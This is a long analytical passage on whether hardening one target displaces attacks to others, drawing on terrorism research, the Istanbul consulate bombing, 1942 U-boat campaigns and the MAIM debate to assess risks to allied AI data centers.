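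Perry and his co-authors call the change in Jerusalem adaptation, meaning that other people later discover a weakness, rather than displacement, in which the same offenders switch. They think the firebombers were probably not the people who had organized suicide bombings. This is plausible, since a suicide bombing takes handlers, bomb makers and weeks of planning, but they inferred it from the nature of the attacks and did not trace the attackers. One piece of their evidence points toward displacement. Amjad Abidi, an Islamic Jihad leader in Jenin, told Israeli interrogators that the barrier had forced him and a colleague to change their targets.

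Israel was also fighting the groups directly. Its army began a large offensive in West Bank cities at the end of March 2002, days before the quarter in which construction of the barrier started. Soldiers and police used the barrier as a base for patrols, arrests and intelligence work on both sides of it. Perry and his co-authors argue that the barrier shouldn't be separated from these operations, because planners designed the two to work together. That is reasonable for judging Israel's policy as a whole, but it makes the case less useful for predicting the effect of a purely defensive measure. Arrests in Jenin can prevent attacks on both sides of the barrier, whereas interceptors at one data center don't catch anyone who is planning to attack another.

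The Security Agency also let the researchers see its classified warnings for 1999 to 2009. The number of specific, immediate threats barely changed. If those warnings are a fair guide, terrorists kept planning attacks but failed to carry them out, so Israel foiled attacks more than it deterred them.

### Did attacks on hardened targets become deadlier?

An attacker who stays with a hardened target might use more force, such as sending fifty drones instead of ten against a shielded data center. Henda Hsu and David McDowall looked for a similar response among terrorists, in a study summarized in the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017). They examined attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001, and checked whether more of them caused at least one casualty other than the terrorists after governments strengthened security. They found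 no sign that these attacks became deadlier.

Their measure records whether an attack killed or injured anyone, but not how many people. An attack that killed three hundred people counts the same as one that injured a guard, so the measure could miss a shift toward fewer but much larger attacks. The study period also ends in 2001, so it provides limited evidence of how terrorists responded to the security measures that followed September 11.

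Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020), in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, found that 23% of attacks on American targets overseas were fatal before October 2001 and about 64% afterwards. At those rates, the number of attacks would have had to fall by almost two thirds for the number of fatal attacks to stay the same. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan explain much of the change, though. Excluding those two countries, the increase was 18 percentage points instead of 41.

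Attackers sometimes choose stronger methods for stronger targets. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* (2020) reports that militant groups were more likely to use suicide attacks against military targets, and to succeed with them. That study compared hard targets with soft ones, while Hsu and McDowall compared the same types of target before and after hardening, so both findings can be right. Suicide bombers may choose a base because it is military rather than because its security was recently increased.

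Hardening can also make a target more attractive. *Target Hardening and Terrorist Signaling* argues that if terrorists attack to show strength or determination, attacking a well-defended airport impresses people more, even when the attack fails. The paper's main example is al-Qaeda's changing view of aviation after 2001. In the scoring model, the shield then lowers p but raises v, and even a failed attack has some value to the attacker. If attackers think this way, a visible shield at A will displace fewer attacks than the model predicts from the lower p alone.

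### Seven usable studies out of 20,000

In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) reviewed the field for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policies. They found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism. Eighty appeared to evaluate a counter-terrorism measure, but only 21 tested whether the measure had made a difference, and ten of those met the reviewers' standard of moderate rigor. The reviewers set aside three medical studies, leaving seven, none of which was a randomized experiment.

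The reviewers combined the results on airport security and estimated that hijackings fell by 6.3 per period and other terrorist attacks rose by 6.8. Both changes were statistically significant, but they are not enough to establish a displacement rate of 108%, which is the increase divided by the decrease.

The periods were months in one study and quarters in most others. The "other attacks" include assassinations, hostage-takings and incidents with deaths or injuries, so a single assassination could be counted two or three times in the average under different categories. The studies were also not independent. Of the 16 short-run results that the reviewers chart for airport security, one is Landes's and the other 15 come from papers by Enders, Sandler or their co-author Jon Cauley. Those papers all drew mainly on versions of the same chronology of attacks, so the apparent agreement among the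 studies is closer to one research program's finding than to several separate confirmations.

The reviewers also averaged all the airport results and got −0.96, which was not significantly different from zero. They take this to mean that the good and bad effects cancel out, but an average of results does not measure the change in total attacks. Suppose five studies each found the same drop of 6 hijackings, and one study found 3 more kidnappings, 3 more assassinations and 3 more barricade missions. The average of these eight results is −2.6, although total attacks have risen by 3. The average depends on how often researchers studied each type of attack.

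The same problem affects the reviewers' result for embassies. They found no significant effect overall (−0.45, 95% CI −2.17 to 1.27) and concluded that fortifying embassies does not appear to reduce attacks on them. But the results they combined include hijackings and assassinations as well as attacks on the buildings. If fortification reduced barricade missions and increased assassinations, as Enders and Sandler report, the average would be near zero, so it can't show whether fortification displaced attacks or had no effect.

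Lum and colleagues acknowledged these limits and repeatedly warned readers to treat the combined figures as illustrations. The review's most secure conclusion is that governments were spending tens of billions of dollars on measures that almost nobody had evaluated.

Later assessments rely heavily on the same research. *Reducing the anticipated benefits or likelihood of success of an attack*, a 2012 START summary, reviews Enders and Sandler, Dugan and her colleagues, and the Campbell review, and concludes that some defensive measures reduce terrorism while others only displace it. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, rates airport screening "Promising" based on the Campbell figures for hijackings. It also notes that the total effect on terrorism was not significant, and that four of the five airport studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so their findings may have little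 relevance to airport security today.

### Why the findings conflict

The findings conflict partly because the researchers count different attacks as substitutes. Enders and Sandler allowed almost any terrorist attack to replace a hijacking, which risks counting coincidences as displacement. Clarke and Newman looked for something much closer to the original crime, at the risk of missing real shifts. Researchers studying data centers would face the same choice. If a patron shielded A's data center and a saboteur cut B's subsea cables instead, a researcher would find displacement by counting all attacks on digital infrastructure, but not by counting only attacks on data centers.

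Which attackers a study counts matters just as much. A worldwide count can include groups that had no interest in the protected target, while a study of known hijackers leaves out newcomers. Newcomers matter to a patron because its allies suffer the same loss whether an old attacker switches targets or a new one takes advantage of weaker defenses.

Other changes that coincide with hardening can bias estimates of displacement in opposite directions. If kidnapping was spreading in 1973 anyway, Enders and Sandler overestimated displacement. If Israeli raids were suppressing attacks on both sides of the barrier, Perry and his co-authors underestimated it. Neither study can rule out that their results differ mainly because of these other changes, and that hardening alone would have displaced attacks to a similar degree in both cases.

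Staggered timing offers the best way around the problem, and Israel's barrier came close to providing it. When one segment closes in 2003 and the next in 2004, a nationwide offensive affects both, while displacement from the closed segment should increase attacks only at the open one. The comparison works only if attackers want to target the open segment and there are enough attacks to detect a change. A patron that shielded its allies' data centers one after another would create a similar sequence, but with only a handful of attacks, even a large shift could look like chance.

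## Did hardening some countries move terrorism to others?

After September 11, 2001, the United States and other rich countries tightened security at home more than most poor countries could afford to. Terrorists who compare targets should then have moved some attacks to poorer countries. This is the closest case in terrorism research to the problem of A and B, because the hardened and open targets were in different countries. The match isn't exact, since the United States was mainly protecting itself rather than one of several allies.

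### Where attacks went after 2001

In *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography* (2005; journal publication 2006), Enders and Sandler tested whether terrorism had shifted from hardened countries to others. They sorted about 12,500 transnational attacks from 1968 to 2003 by the income and region of the country where each took place. An attack is transnational if its attackers, victims or location involve more than one country. About 40% of the attacks targeted American people or property, and Enders and Sandler also analyzed those separately.

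They again used autoregressions with interventions, this time with two terms for September 11, one for a temporary shock and one for a lasting change. They also included terms for the rise of religious fundamentalist terrorism in late 1979 and the end of the Cold War in late 1991.

The table gives the average number of attacks per quarter for the nine quarters before and the nine quarters after the quarter containing September 11.

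| Location | All targets | American targets | Attacks with American casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 33.1 → 26.3 | 13.9 → 13.6 | 1.9 → 6.7 |
| Middle-income countries | 3.7 → 7.3 | 1.0 → 4.3 | 0.4 → 1.0 |
| High-income countries | 5.6 → 12.9 | 1.8 → 6.2 | 0.2 → 1.8 |
| Western Hemisphere | 12.3 → 5.3 | 9.2 → 3.3 | 0.4 → 0.8 |
| Europe | 6.3 → 10.8 | 1.8 → 4.7 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Eurasia | 2.3 → 1.0 | 0.7 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
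| Africa | 9.4 → 2.4 | 1.8 → 1.0 | 0.4 → 0.1 |
| Middle East | 4.8 → 15.0 | 1.3 → 7.6 | 0.3 → 4.8 |
| Asia | 7.8 → 13.0 | 2.0 → 7.6 | 0.8 → 3.1 |

Low-income countries' share of all attacks fell from 74% to 57%, although Enders and Sandler had expected attacks to move from rich countries to poor ones. Their equations showed no lasting change in rich countries and, if anything, a decline in poor ones. They then tried a simpler division, between the 31 richest countries and all others, and again found no general shift toward poor countries.

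They made an exception for attacks that killed or injured Americans. These rose from 2.6 to 9.4 a quarter, and most of the increase was in low-income countries. But those countries' share of such attacks barely changed, from about 70% before September 11 to about 71% afterwards. The attacks became more common in all three income groups, so the increase doesn't show that they moved from one group to another.

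The regional results look more like displacement. Attacks on American targets fell in the Western Hemisphere and rose in the Middle East and Asia, which Enders and Sandler call a "clear transference". Only the rise in the Middle East is statistically significant at the 5% level. It starts at 3.9 extra attacks a quarter and grows to 5.3 in the long run.

However, there were few transnational attacks on American soil that could have moved elsewhere. The whole high-income group, which includes the United States, averaged only 1.8 attacks on American targets a quarter before September 11. At least 7.4 of the 9.2 attacks a quarter in the Western Hemisphere must therefore have taken place in poorer countries to the south, which US homeland security did not protect. Attacks in the Middle East and Asia together rose by 11.8 a quarter. Even if every attack on American soil had moved there, that would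 explain less than a sixth of the increase.

Displacement could still have been larger if, without the new security, al-Qaeda would have attacked the United States much more often after 2001. The averages neither rule this out nor support it. The same difficulty applies to attacks with American casualties, which rose by 6.8 a quarter in the Middle East and Asia combined but fell by only 0.2 in the rest of the world.

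The choice of baseline also matters, because the two years before September 11 were unusually quiet. From 1992 to mid-2001, the Middle East averaged 12.9 attacks a quarter on targets of all nationalities, not far below the 15.0 that followed, so the apparent tripling in the table is mostly a return to normal. Attacks on American targets rose sharply even against this longer baseline, from 2.9 a quarter in the Middle East and 2.4 in Asia to 7.6 in each.

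### A disputed list of poor countries

The economist Piotr Lis repeated the income half of the study with data up to 2007. In *Impact of Selected Historical Events on the Income-Based Distribution of Terrorism* (2011), he concluded that September 11 had no lasting effect on how terrorism was distributed among rich, middle-income and poor countries. He attributes most of the differences from the earlier results to Enders and Sandler's inconsistent use of the World Bank's income classes.

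Lis's thesis, *Essays on Economics of Terrorism and Armed Conflict* (2011), notes that Enders and Sandler wrote that Mexico had risen from the low-income group to the middle-income one, and that Poland had temporarily dropped from the middle-income group to the low-income one. The World Bank never classed either country as low-income, so Enders and Sandler's low-income group probably included other middle-income countries too. This would explain why they found so few attacks in middle-income countries, while Lis found that most attacks with casualties took place there.

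Lis used ITERATE, which Enders and Sandler had also used, and a dataset from the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT). The two datasets give different results for rich countries. The MIPT data show a lasting rise in attacks there after September 11, but the rise disappears when Lis leaves out Israel, where the second intifada was under way.

Lis also used a different statistical model, the negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance of the counts to exceed their mean. For series with many quiet quarters, Enders and Sandler had used the Poisson distribution, which assumes the two are equal. They defended this by pointing to the variances in their data, but the "variance" column in their January 2005 draft must contain standard deviations. One series in it ranges from 10 to 242 around a mean of 66, which is impossible with a variance of 44. If 44 is the standard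 deviation, the variance is about 1,900. A Poisson model can make chance swings look significant when counts vary this much.

Lis's results don't refute everything in Enders and Sandler's study. They had reported lasting increases in attacks on Americans in several income groups of countries. Lis's estimates for these increases were not significantly different from zero, and he marked the earlier findings "maybe" instead of rejecting them. He also didn't test the regional results, which don't depend on income classes, so his main correction doesn't affect the reported rise in the Middle East.

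Later papers have cited the 2006 article for claims that go beyond its findings. *The Changing Nonlinear Relationship between Income and Terrorism* (Enders, Hoover and Sandler, 2014) cites it when stating that attacks shifted to poorer countries as homeland security improved. *Poverty, Political Freedom and the Roots of Terrorism in Developing Countries* (Bandyopadhyay and Younas, 2011) cites it for the idea that enforcement in rich countries may have deflected terrorism to developing ones.

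Yearly counts from Bandyopadhyay and Younas show that transnational attacks in 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from an average of 42 a year in 1998–2000 to 22 a year in 2002–2007. In 125 developing countries, not counting Iraq, they rose from 71 to 134 a year. By this rough comparison, displacement could explain only about a third of the increase, unless attacks in rich countries would otherwise have grown. Domestic terrorism also accounted for about nine tenths of the total increase in developing countries, and people who attack targets in their own country over a local dispute were probably not choosing between that and an attack in a rich country.

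### American targets at home and abroad

Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, asked more directly whether hardening the United States after September 11 had reduced attacks inside the country and increased attacks on American targets abroad. They used counts from the Global Terrorism Database for 1994 to 2013 to estimate a vector autoregression, with one equation for attacks at home and one for attacks abroad.

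Attacks fell significantly in both places. The authors therefore reject displacement, and they attribute its absence to most terrorists' limited capabilities. Most foreign groups that hate the United States are fighting local conflicts and mainly attack non-American targets at home. Only a handful have ever operated in another country. Most of these groups could not have attacked inside the United States even before the new defenses, so the defenses did not push them toward other targets. In the three-site example, A would already have scored below zero for such a group, so shielding it would not change the group's choice of target.

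This is a good reason not to expect a rise abroad, but it doesn't explain the fall. As with metal detectors in 1973, the estimate also includes the effects of whatever else changed at the time, in this case wars, arrests and intelligence work. These effects could hide some displacement. If arrests alone would have cut attacks abroad from 40 to 20, and hardening the United States added 5, the count would still drop to 25, and hardening would appear to have moved no attacks. The finding makes a large displacement unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one.

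Hsu and colleagues' finding also seems to conflict with Enders and Sandler's averages, in which attacks on American targets worldwide rose from 16.7 to 24.1 per quarter. But Enders and Sandler's data end in 2003, ten years before Hsu and colleagues' data. A short surge followed by a long decline would fit both studies. Bandyopadhyay and Younas's counts of transnational attacks in developing countries roughly follow that pattern, falling from 207 in 2002 to 82 in 2007, although they include targets of all nationalities. The databases also differ, since ITERATE includes hoaxes and plots that the authorities foiled.

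Fewer attacks did not necessarily mean fewer deaths. In 2020, the same researchers found that a larger share of attacks on American targets overseas had become fatal, but they saw no significant change for non-American targets. The cause was therefore specific to American targets. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to American counterterrorism in general, which includes the wars as well as the defenses at home.

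### Two consulates in Istanbul

On November 20, 2003, a truck bomb at the British consulate in Istanbul killed 17 people, including the consul. The American consulate had been nearby until June, when the United States moved it to a more secure site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blasts Won't Shatter Turkey's Ties to West*. The START review of deterrence research cites the bombing as an example of displacement. Drawing on the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, it says American defenses persuaded an al-Qaeda cell to attack the less protected British building instead. START calls the American building an embassy, but it was the consulate.

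The story can be traced to *Where Birds Don't Fly*, Friedman's newspaper column about the new consulate. In DefenceTalk's copy of the column, a captured suspect "reportedly" told Turkish police that his group had wanted to blow up the American consulate, but that when they inspected it, they found it so secure that "they don't let birds fly" there. This account is secondhand at best, and Friedman doesn't name the suspect.

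There is better evidence for the plot as a whole. *Al-Qaeda's Hand In Istanbul Plot, Turks Met with Bin Laden* (Vick, 2007) draws on interrogation transcripts that were evidence in the trial of about 70 defendants. It never mentions the American consulate, but it describes a different change of plan. The cell first meant to storm a meeting of Turkish business leaders and hold them for ransom. Shortly before September 11, al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atef, objected that 15 men were a lot to lose in one operation and suggested truck bombs.

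Other accounts describe a switch that did involve defenses. According to a police summary reported by CBS News, a suspect named Fevzi Yitiz told interrogators that Osama bin Laden had first suggested attacking Incirlik, an air base in Turkey that American troops use, or American and Israeli ships at the port of Mersin. Yitiz said security at both made this too difficult. The Jamestown Foundation's *Turkey in Denial of al-Qaeda Threat* says that Atef, not bin Laden, made the suggestion, and that the alternative to Incirlik was an Israeli tourist ship bound for Antalya. It agrees that the militants thought an assault on Incirlik was impossible.

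The evidence therefore best supports the account that the cell gave up on attacking a guarded air base and later bombed two synagogues, a British bank and the British consulate. The targets changed from American forces to British diplomats and Turkish civilians, but they were still in Turkey. If the cell's members did consider the new American consulate in 2003, they had good reason to choose another target rather than stop, because they had been preparing since May 2002 and could drive their truck bombs to any address in Istanbul.

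The attackers may have wanted to hit Britain anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Twin Attacks Appear Timed to Deliver a Message* interpreted the bombings as a warning to Washington's chief ally in Iraq. But an analyst in PBS's *Terror Attack in Turkey* called the British consulate a target of convenience because the American one was much harder to reach. Both were guesses made soon after the attack.

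One case like this can show that some terrorists inspect targets and reject the guarded ones, but not how often they then attack something else. More such cases wouldn't help much. Police questioned these suspects because bombs had gone off, and a cell that gave up after seeing a wall would probably never have made the news, so the known cases overstate how often displacement happens. The wall also didn't end the threat to the American consulate, which gunmen attacked in 2008, as DW reported at the time.

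### War and new groups

The rise in attacks on Americans in the Middle East and Asia is the finding that most needs explaining, and war is an obvious possible explanation. The invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq brought soldiers, contractors and aid workers within reach of people who could never have attacked New York. In the model, this adds easy targets, which would attract attacks even if no other target had been hardened.

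The Iraq war can't account for the whole rise in Enders and Sandler's data, because it covers only about the last three of their nine quarters. ITERATE also leaves out attacks on occupying troops, though it includes kidnappings of foreign workers. Iraq accounts for a large share of attacks in later years. By the MIPT count, 45% of all international attacks between May 2003 and the end of 2007 took place there. Lis shows that the counts differ widely between databases. For 2005, MIPT lists 177 attacks in Iraq and ITERATE lists 45.

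Attacks on non-American targets provide a partial test. If American homeland security was pushing attacks abroad, these should not have changed much. In the Middle East they more than doubled, from 3.4 to 7.4 a quarter, so something else must have contributed there. In Asia they barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.4, while attacks on American targets nearly quadrupled. Displacement is therefore more plausible in Asia, but anger over the war in Afghanistan would have produced the same pattern.

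Lis also found that attacks in rich countries fell after the invasion of Iraq, by about 17 a quarter in the MIPT data, with a similar result in ITERATE. This could be an unusual kind of displacement. He suggests that Western troops close to the terrorists' home kept them occupied, or that better security in rich countries had begun to work. Part of the MIPT decline comes from Israel, where the count dropped from 106 attacks in 2002 to 6 in 2004. If Lis's first suggestion is right, attackers turned away from rich countries because they had an easier target nearby, not because rich countries were better defended.

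The groups were also changing. Enders and colleagues explain that left-wing groups carried out many of their attacks in rich countries in the 1970s and 1980s. By the early 1990s, many of these groups had disbanded or their members were in prison. Religious groups, meanwhile, grew from 2 of 64 active terrorist groups in 1980 to 25 of 58 in 1995, and they often attacked foreigners in the groups' home regions. Attacks can therefore move from Europe to the Middle East even if no attacker changes targets.

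Enders and Sandler's model includes terms for sudden changes of this sort in 1979 and 1991, but it doesn't account for a gradual change. Lis found that attacks shifted toward the poorest countries after the Cold War, a decade before the security measures of 2001. He estimates that the end of the Cold War eventually reduced attacks worldwide by 32 to 54 a quarter, depending on the dataset. He found no lasting worldwide effect of September 11 in either dataset.

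None of these studies gives good evidence that hardening rich countries sent many attacks to poor ones. That is only mildly reassuring for B, because Hsu and colleagues explain it by arguing that most terrorists could not reach the United States, so they had no attacks there to divert. Two neighboring allies within range of the same drones are much closer substitutes as targets than New York and Karachi.

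## Would a state saboteur switch targets as terrorists do?

The cell that gave up on Incirlik air base could bomb a bank in Istanbul and still achieve much of what it wanted. A government that sabotages a data center often wants something narrower, such as a delay to one project, which attacking another data center may not achieve. A government also has bases, cities and trade to lose, and how much it risks depends on whose territory it strikes. But it can switch targets more easily than a terrorist cell, because it already has satellites, missiles and trained hackers. What it does when the patron shields A depends largely on its aim.

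### What the saboteur wants

A rival government that wants to stop one training run at A gains almost nothing by wrecking B if B only runs a chatbot. If the patron shields A, the rival has to get through the shield, find another way to hurt the same project, or give up.

The case is different if B is the site where the developer would restart the run. Suppose the rival gains its 10 only by knocking out both sites, and each attack subtracts 3 from its score. With no shield, attacking both scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 0.4, which is barely worthwhile. If the patron shields A, the score drops to 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 − 6 = −3.6, and the rival attacks neither. The interceptors at A then protect B too, which is diffusion of benefits rather than displacement.

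An enemy that wants to deny an army its computing has more choice of targets, because an army that mainly runs finished models can often send its requests to another site. Suppose the army uses five equal sites and needs any four of them. Its enemy has to knock out any two. Perfect shields at three sites would still leave two open, so the army would have to shield a fourth to prevent the attack. If the enemy can't tell which sites do military work, it may also consider attacking any large site that the same company runs.

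Such attacks may have nothing to do with who leads in AI. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI sector to weaken or coerce its opponent. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites in March 2026 also came during a war that was not about AI.

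A government that wants to punish A for its alliance can hit almost anything A values, including refineries, ports and airports, but all of these are in A. If its drones can't reach the data center, it may send them to the port instead, and B is at little risk unless it has given the same offense. Terrorists don't seem to punish countries for their alliances very consistently. Tamamizu (2025) found little evidence that defense pacts affect transnational terrorism, though a government may behave differently.

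An adversary that wants to burden the patron has the widest choice of targets. It can attack any ally's data center, or an embassy, a base or a tanker, as long as the patron has to spend money, use up interceptors or reassure a worried ally. Defenses at A could easily divert this attack to another target. But the adversary might also keep attacking A, because making the patron use an expensive interceptor on a cheap drone serves its purpose even if the drone never reaches the data center.

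A country under a patron's protection may even be the better target if the adversary hopes to show that the patron can't protect its allies. The Belfer Center's *Russian Threats to NATO's Eastern Flank* (2026) describes Russia as using covert pressure and open military threats to weaken NATO. A saboteur with that aim has a reason to attack NATO members rather than non-members.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

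*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage a rival's bid to be the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state could use such a system to dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper calls this threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argues that it already exists and could discourage states from making the attempt.

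Under this theory, the rival's target is a particular project rather than data centers in general. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to allow enough inspection for rivals to spare sites that only serve consumers. Their escalation ladder starts with spying, then moves to secret tampering, open cyberattacks, and strikes on data centers or their power plants. Attacks on many data centers, or threats to assets unrelated to AI, come only at the top. So a rival that couldn't get through A's air defenses would probably try another method against the same project, or threaten something else the United States values, before it bombed an unrelated data center in B.

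The theory also implies that a shield could invite an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state that hardens its project while refusing talks and inspections will confirm its rivals' fears. In the model, such a shield lowers p but raises v. It may not lower p by much, since according to Hendrycks and his original co-authors, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Interceptors should do better against a country that has only drones.

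Other analysts doubt that rivals would attempt this kind of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, since China could stay close behind by stealing American models and would probably still have nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also argues that AI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability, so countries have less reason to take extreme measures. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans succeed first and then copy them, in which case wrecking their projects would be counterproductive.

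Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once AI systems can do AI research without people, a lead of a few months could grow too large to overcome. They argue that governments can't base their security on the hope that this won't happen.

Even a frightened government has to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers can approach superintelligence gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line that developers must not cross. They expect the move from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give rivals time to intervene. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line, since nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be for the United States to retaliate.

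Fear of escalation is harder to answer. Wildeford and Delaney recall that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of such a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who did it. That may be true of tampering with software, but Mueller is surely right that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. Fear of retaliation therefore makes covert methods much more likely than missiles, at least in peacetime.

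Wildeford and Delaney also wrote that people regard missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable. This argument is weaker now that Iran and Ukraine have attacked data centers, though both did so during existing wars.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He then gives a 60% chance that China would respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

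A country that hosts American data centers cares about the sabotage whether or not the United States backs down, so the relevant figure is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. This excludes attacks that would cause shorter delays, though most of the sites at risk would be in the United States. These numbers are guesses by one analyst, Delaney, who also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it can't compete in AI.

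### When an alliance promise moves the attack

The model has so far assumed that attacking costs the same everywhere, but retaliation depends partly on the host. Let r be the extra cost the saboteur expects from striking a particular country:

score = p × v − k − r

With k = 3 and no shields, A scores 5 and B scores 3.4. If the patron promises to defend A alone, and the saboteur puts the extra risk at 2, A's score falls to 3 and the attack moves to B, even though the patron has sent A no interceptors. If the patron makes the same promise to A, B and C, all three scores fall by 2 and the saboteur still attacks A. A promise to everyone deters the attack only if the saboteur puts the extra risk at 5 or more.

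The extra risk should be highest for treaty allies. An attack on a NATO member could bring in the whole alliance, and voters seem to take the commitment seriously. *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support* describes a survey of 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries about a hypothetical Russian attack on Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden. Researchers randomly varied whether the target belonged to NATO, and membership increased support for defending it.

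A partner without a treaty has a weaker claim to protection. The Atlantic Council points out that even the American designation "major non-NATO ally" carries no commitment to defend the country. The National Academies' *Post-Cold War Conflict Deterrence* (1997) describes how hard it is to plan deterrence for countries that the United States wants to protect but doesn't consider vital. No country has promised to defend a neutral host, but the United States might still retaliate for an attack on an American company's building and staff there, so r may be above zero wherever American companies operate.

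Promises of protection may divert more attacks to other targets than interceptors do, because patrons rely on promises more. *Being There*, a study of where states station troops, notes that defenders seldom send enough forces to protect a partner because doing this for many allies would cost too much.

Defense pacts can deter attacks on their members, according to a political scientist writing for Good Authority. *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances* (2019) reviews the usual explanation, that aggressors are more confident of beating one country than several. It also notes that scholars still argue about the direction of the relationship, since countries that expect a war have more reason to look for allies.

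These studies don't track whether the attacks that members avoided fell on outsiders instead. The closest evidence concerns Russia. In *The Shadow of Deterrence*, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) model why capable states fight in limited ways. Their summary for E-International Relations describes 82 Russian interventions from 1994 to 2018, which were less intense when the target belonged to NATO. Russia sometimes used special operations where deterrence was weak, but turned to cyberattacks or election interference where it was stronger.

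This pattern is consistent with the idea that alliance promises divert force elsewhere, but doesn't establish it. Russia might have invaded Georgia in 2008 whether or not Estonia was in NATO, and it had other reasons for wanting Crimea, including the naval port at Sevastopol. The data also end four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Evolution of territorial conquest after 1945* finds that states seizing land are similarly cautious. They increasingly choose small areas with few people and no garrison because war is less likely to follow. This preference also doesn't show where they would have gone otherwise.

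Alliances can also harm countries outside them without displacing any attacks. Benson (2013) finds that leaders who want to change the status quo are more likely to start conflicts with non-members if an ally has promised them unconditional support. A better test of displacement would count one adversary's attacks on a non-member before and after another country joined an alliance.

### German submarines in 1942

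In its submarine campaign of 1942, Germany chose among targets while their defenses were changing. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, sent five long-range boats to the American coast, according to a history published by the US Department of Defense. More followed, and they found many merchant ships sailing without escorts.

Weak defenses were only part of the reason for the move. While the United States was neutral, Hitler had restrained attacks on American ships because he didn't want to bring it into the war. Once Germany had declared war, he no longer had that reason for restraint. In the model, this is a fall in r, which would have attracted attacks even if defenses had been the same everywhere.

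The American navy organized its first coastal convoys, groups of merchant ships escorted by warships, in mid-May. The table shows how many ships U-boats sank. The Eastern Sea Frontier was the naval command for most of the Atlantic coast, and the Gulf Sea Frontier covered the waters around Florida and in the Gulf of Mexico.

| 1942 | Eastern Sea Frontier | Gulf Sea Frontier | Wider total |
|---|---|---|---|
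| March | about the same as April | few | – |
| April | 24 (138,121 tons) | few | 73 worldwide |
| May | fewer than in April | 41 (220,000 tons) | 116 in the US Strategic Area |
| June | – | – | 128 worldwide |

The April figures come from the war diary of the Eastern Sea Frontier (1942), the May figures from a naval report on ibiblio, and the June figure from Legion Magazine's *U-boats targeted East Coast shipping in the first half of 1942*. U-boats sank more ships in the US Strategic Area alone in May than they had sunk worldwide in April. About 75 ships were at sea in the Gulf at any time, and U-boats sank more than half that number in a month.

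Several historians describe a deliberate switch. *Destruction in the Atlantic*, a chapter of a naval history, reports that Dönitz diverted boats southward as soon as he learned that the Americans were organizing coastal convoys. The Gulf's regular naval defenses were a small converted yacht and three Coast Guard cutters. Legion Magazine likewise concludes that the convoys encouraged the Germans to look for easier targets in the south. It adds that Canadian tanker convoys between Halifax and Aruba crossed the Eastern Sea Frontier without loss until the end of the summer. The U-boats either avoided these convoys or failed to find them.

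The timing fits displacement less well. The first convoys sailed in the middle of May, but the figure for Gulf losses covers the whole month, and U-boats needed weeks to cross the Atlantic. A U-boat had already sunk a tanker off Cape Canaveral on February 19. Dönitz must either have acted on news of the convoy preparations, as *Destruction in the Atlantic* suggests, or have planned to send boats to the Gulf anyway.

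He was also expanding the campaign. *May 1942*, a book about that month, describes a "frontal attack" that sent U-boats along the entire east coast and into the Gulf at the same time. Germany's first supply submarine had begun refueling other boats at sea that spring, which let them operate farther from home. Both changes would have increased sinkings in the Gulf even if there had been no convoys.

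The number of ships sunk is also a poor measure of how many attacks moved. Ending all sinkings in the Eastern Sea Frontier would have saved 24 ships a month, but the Gulf alone lost 41. Only about four U-boats sank those 41, an average of ten each. A few boats moving from the Atlantic coast to the Gulf could therefore have raised total losses.

The three-site model rules out a move to a more vulnerable target, because an attacker who knew how vulnerable the Gulf was would have gone there first. Dönitz may not have known, or he may have had too few boats that could operate that far away. Defending A can therefore lead an attacker to discover a target that was already more vulnerable, or to find a way to reach one.

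Patrols had grown as well. The blog Weapons and Warfare reports that the Eastern Sea Frontier had 170 army and navy planes by April, yet it lost about as many ships that month as in March. Losses did not fall until May, which suggests that the convoys, or the expectation of them, mattered more than the planes. But crews also needed time to learn how to hunt submarines. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic* attributes the improvement later in 1942 to convoys along with new ships, technology and tactics, and faster sharing of intelligence.

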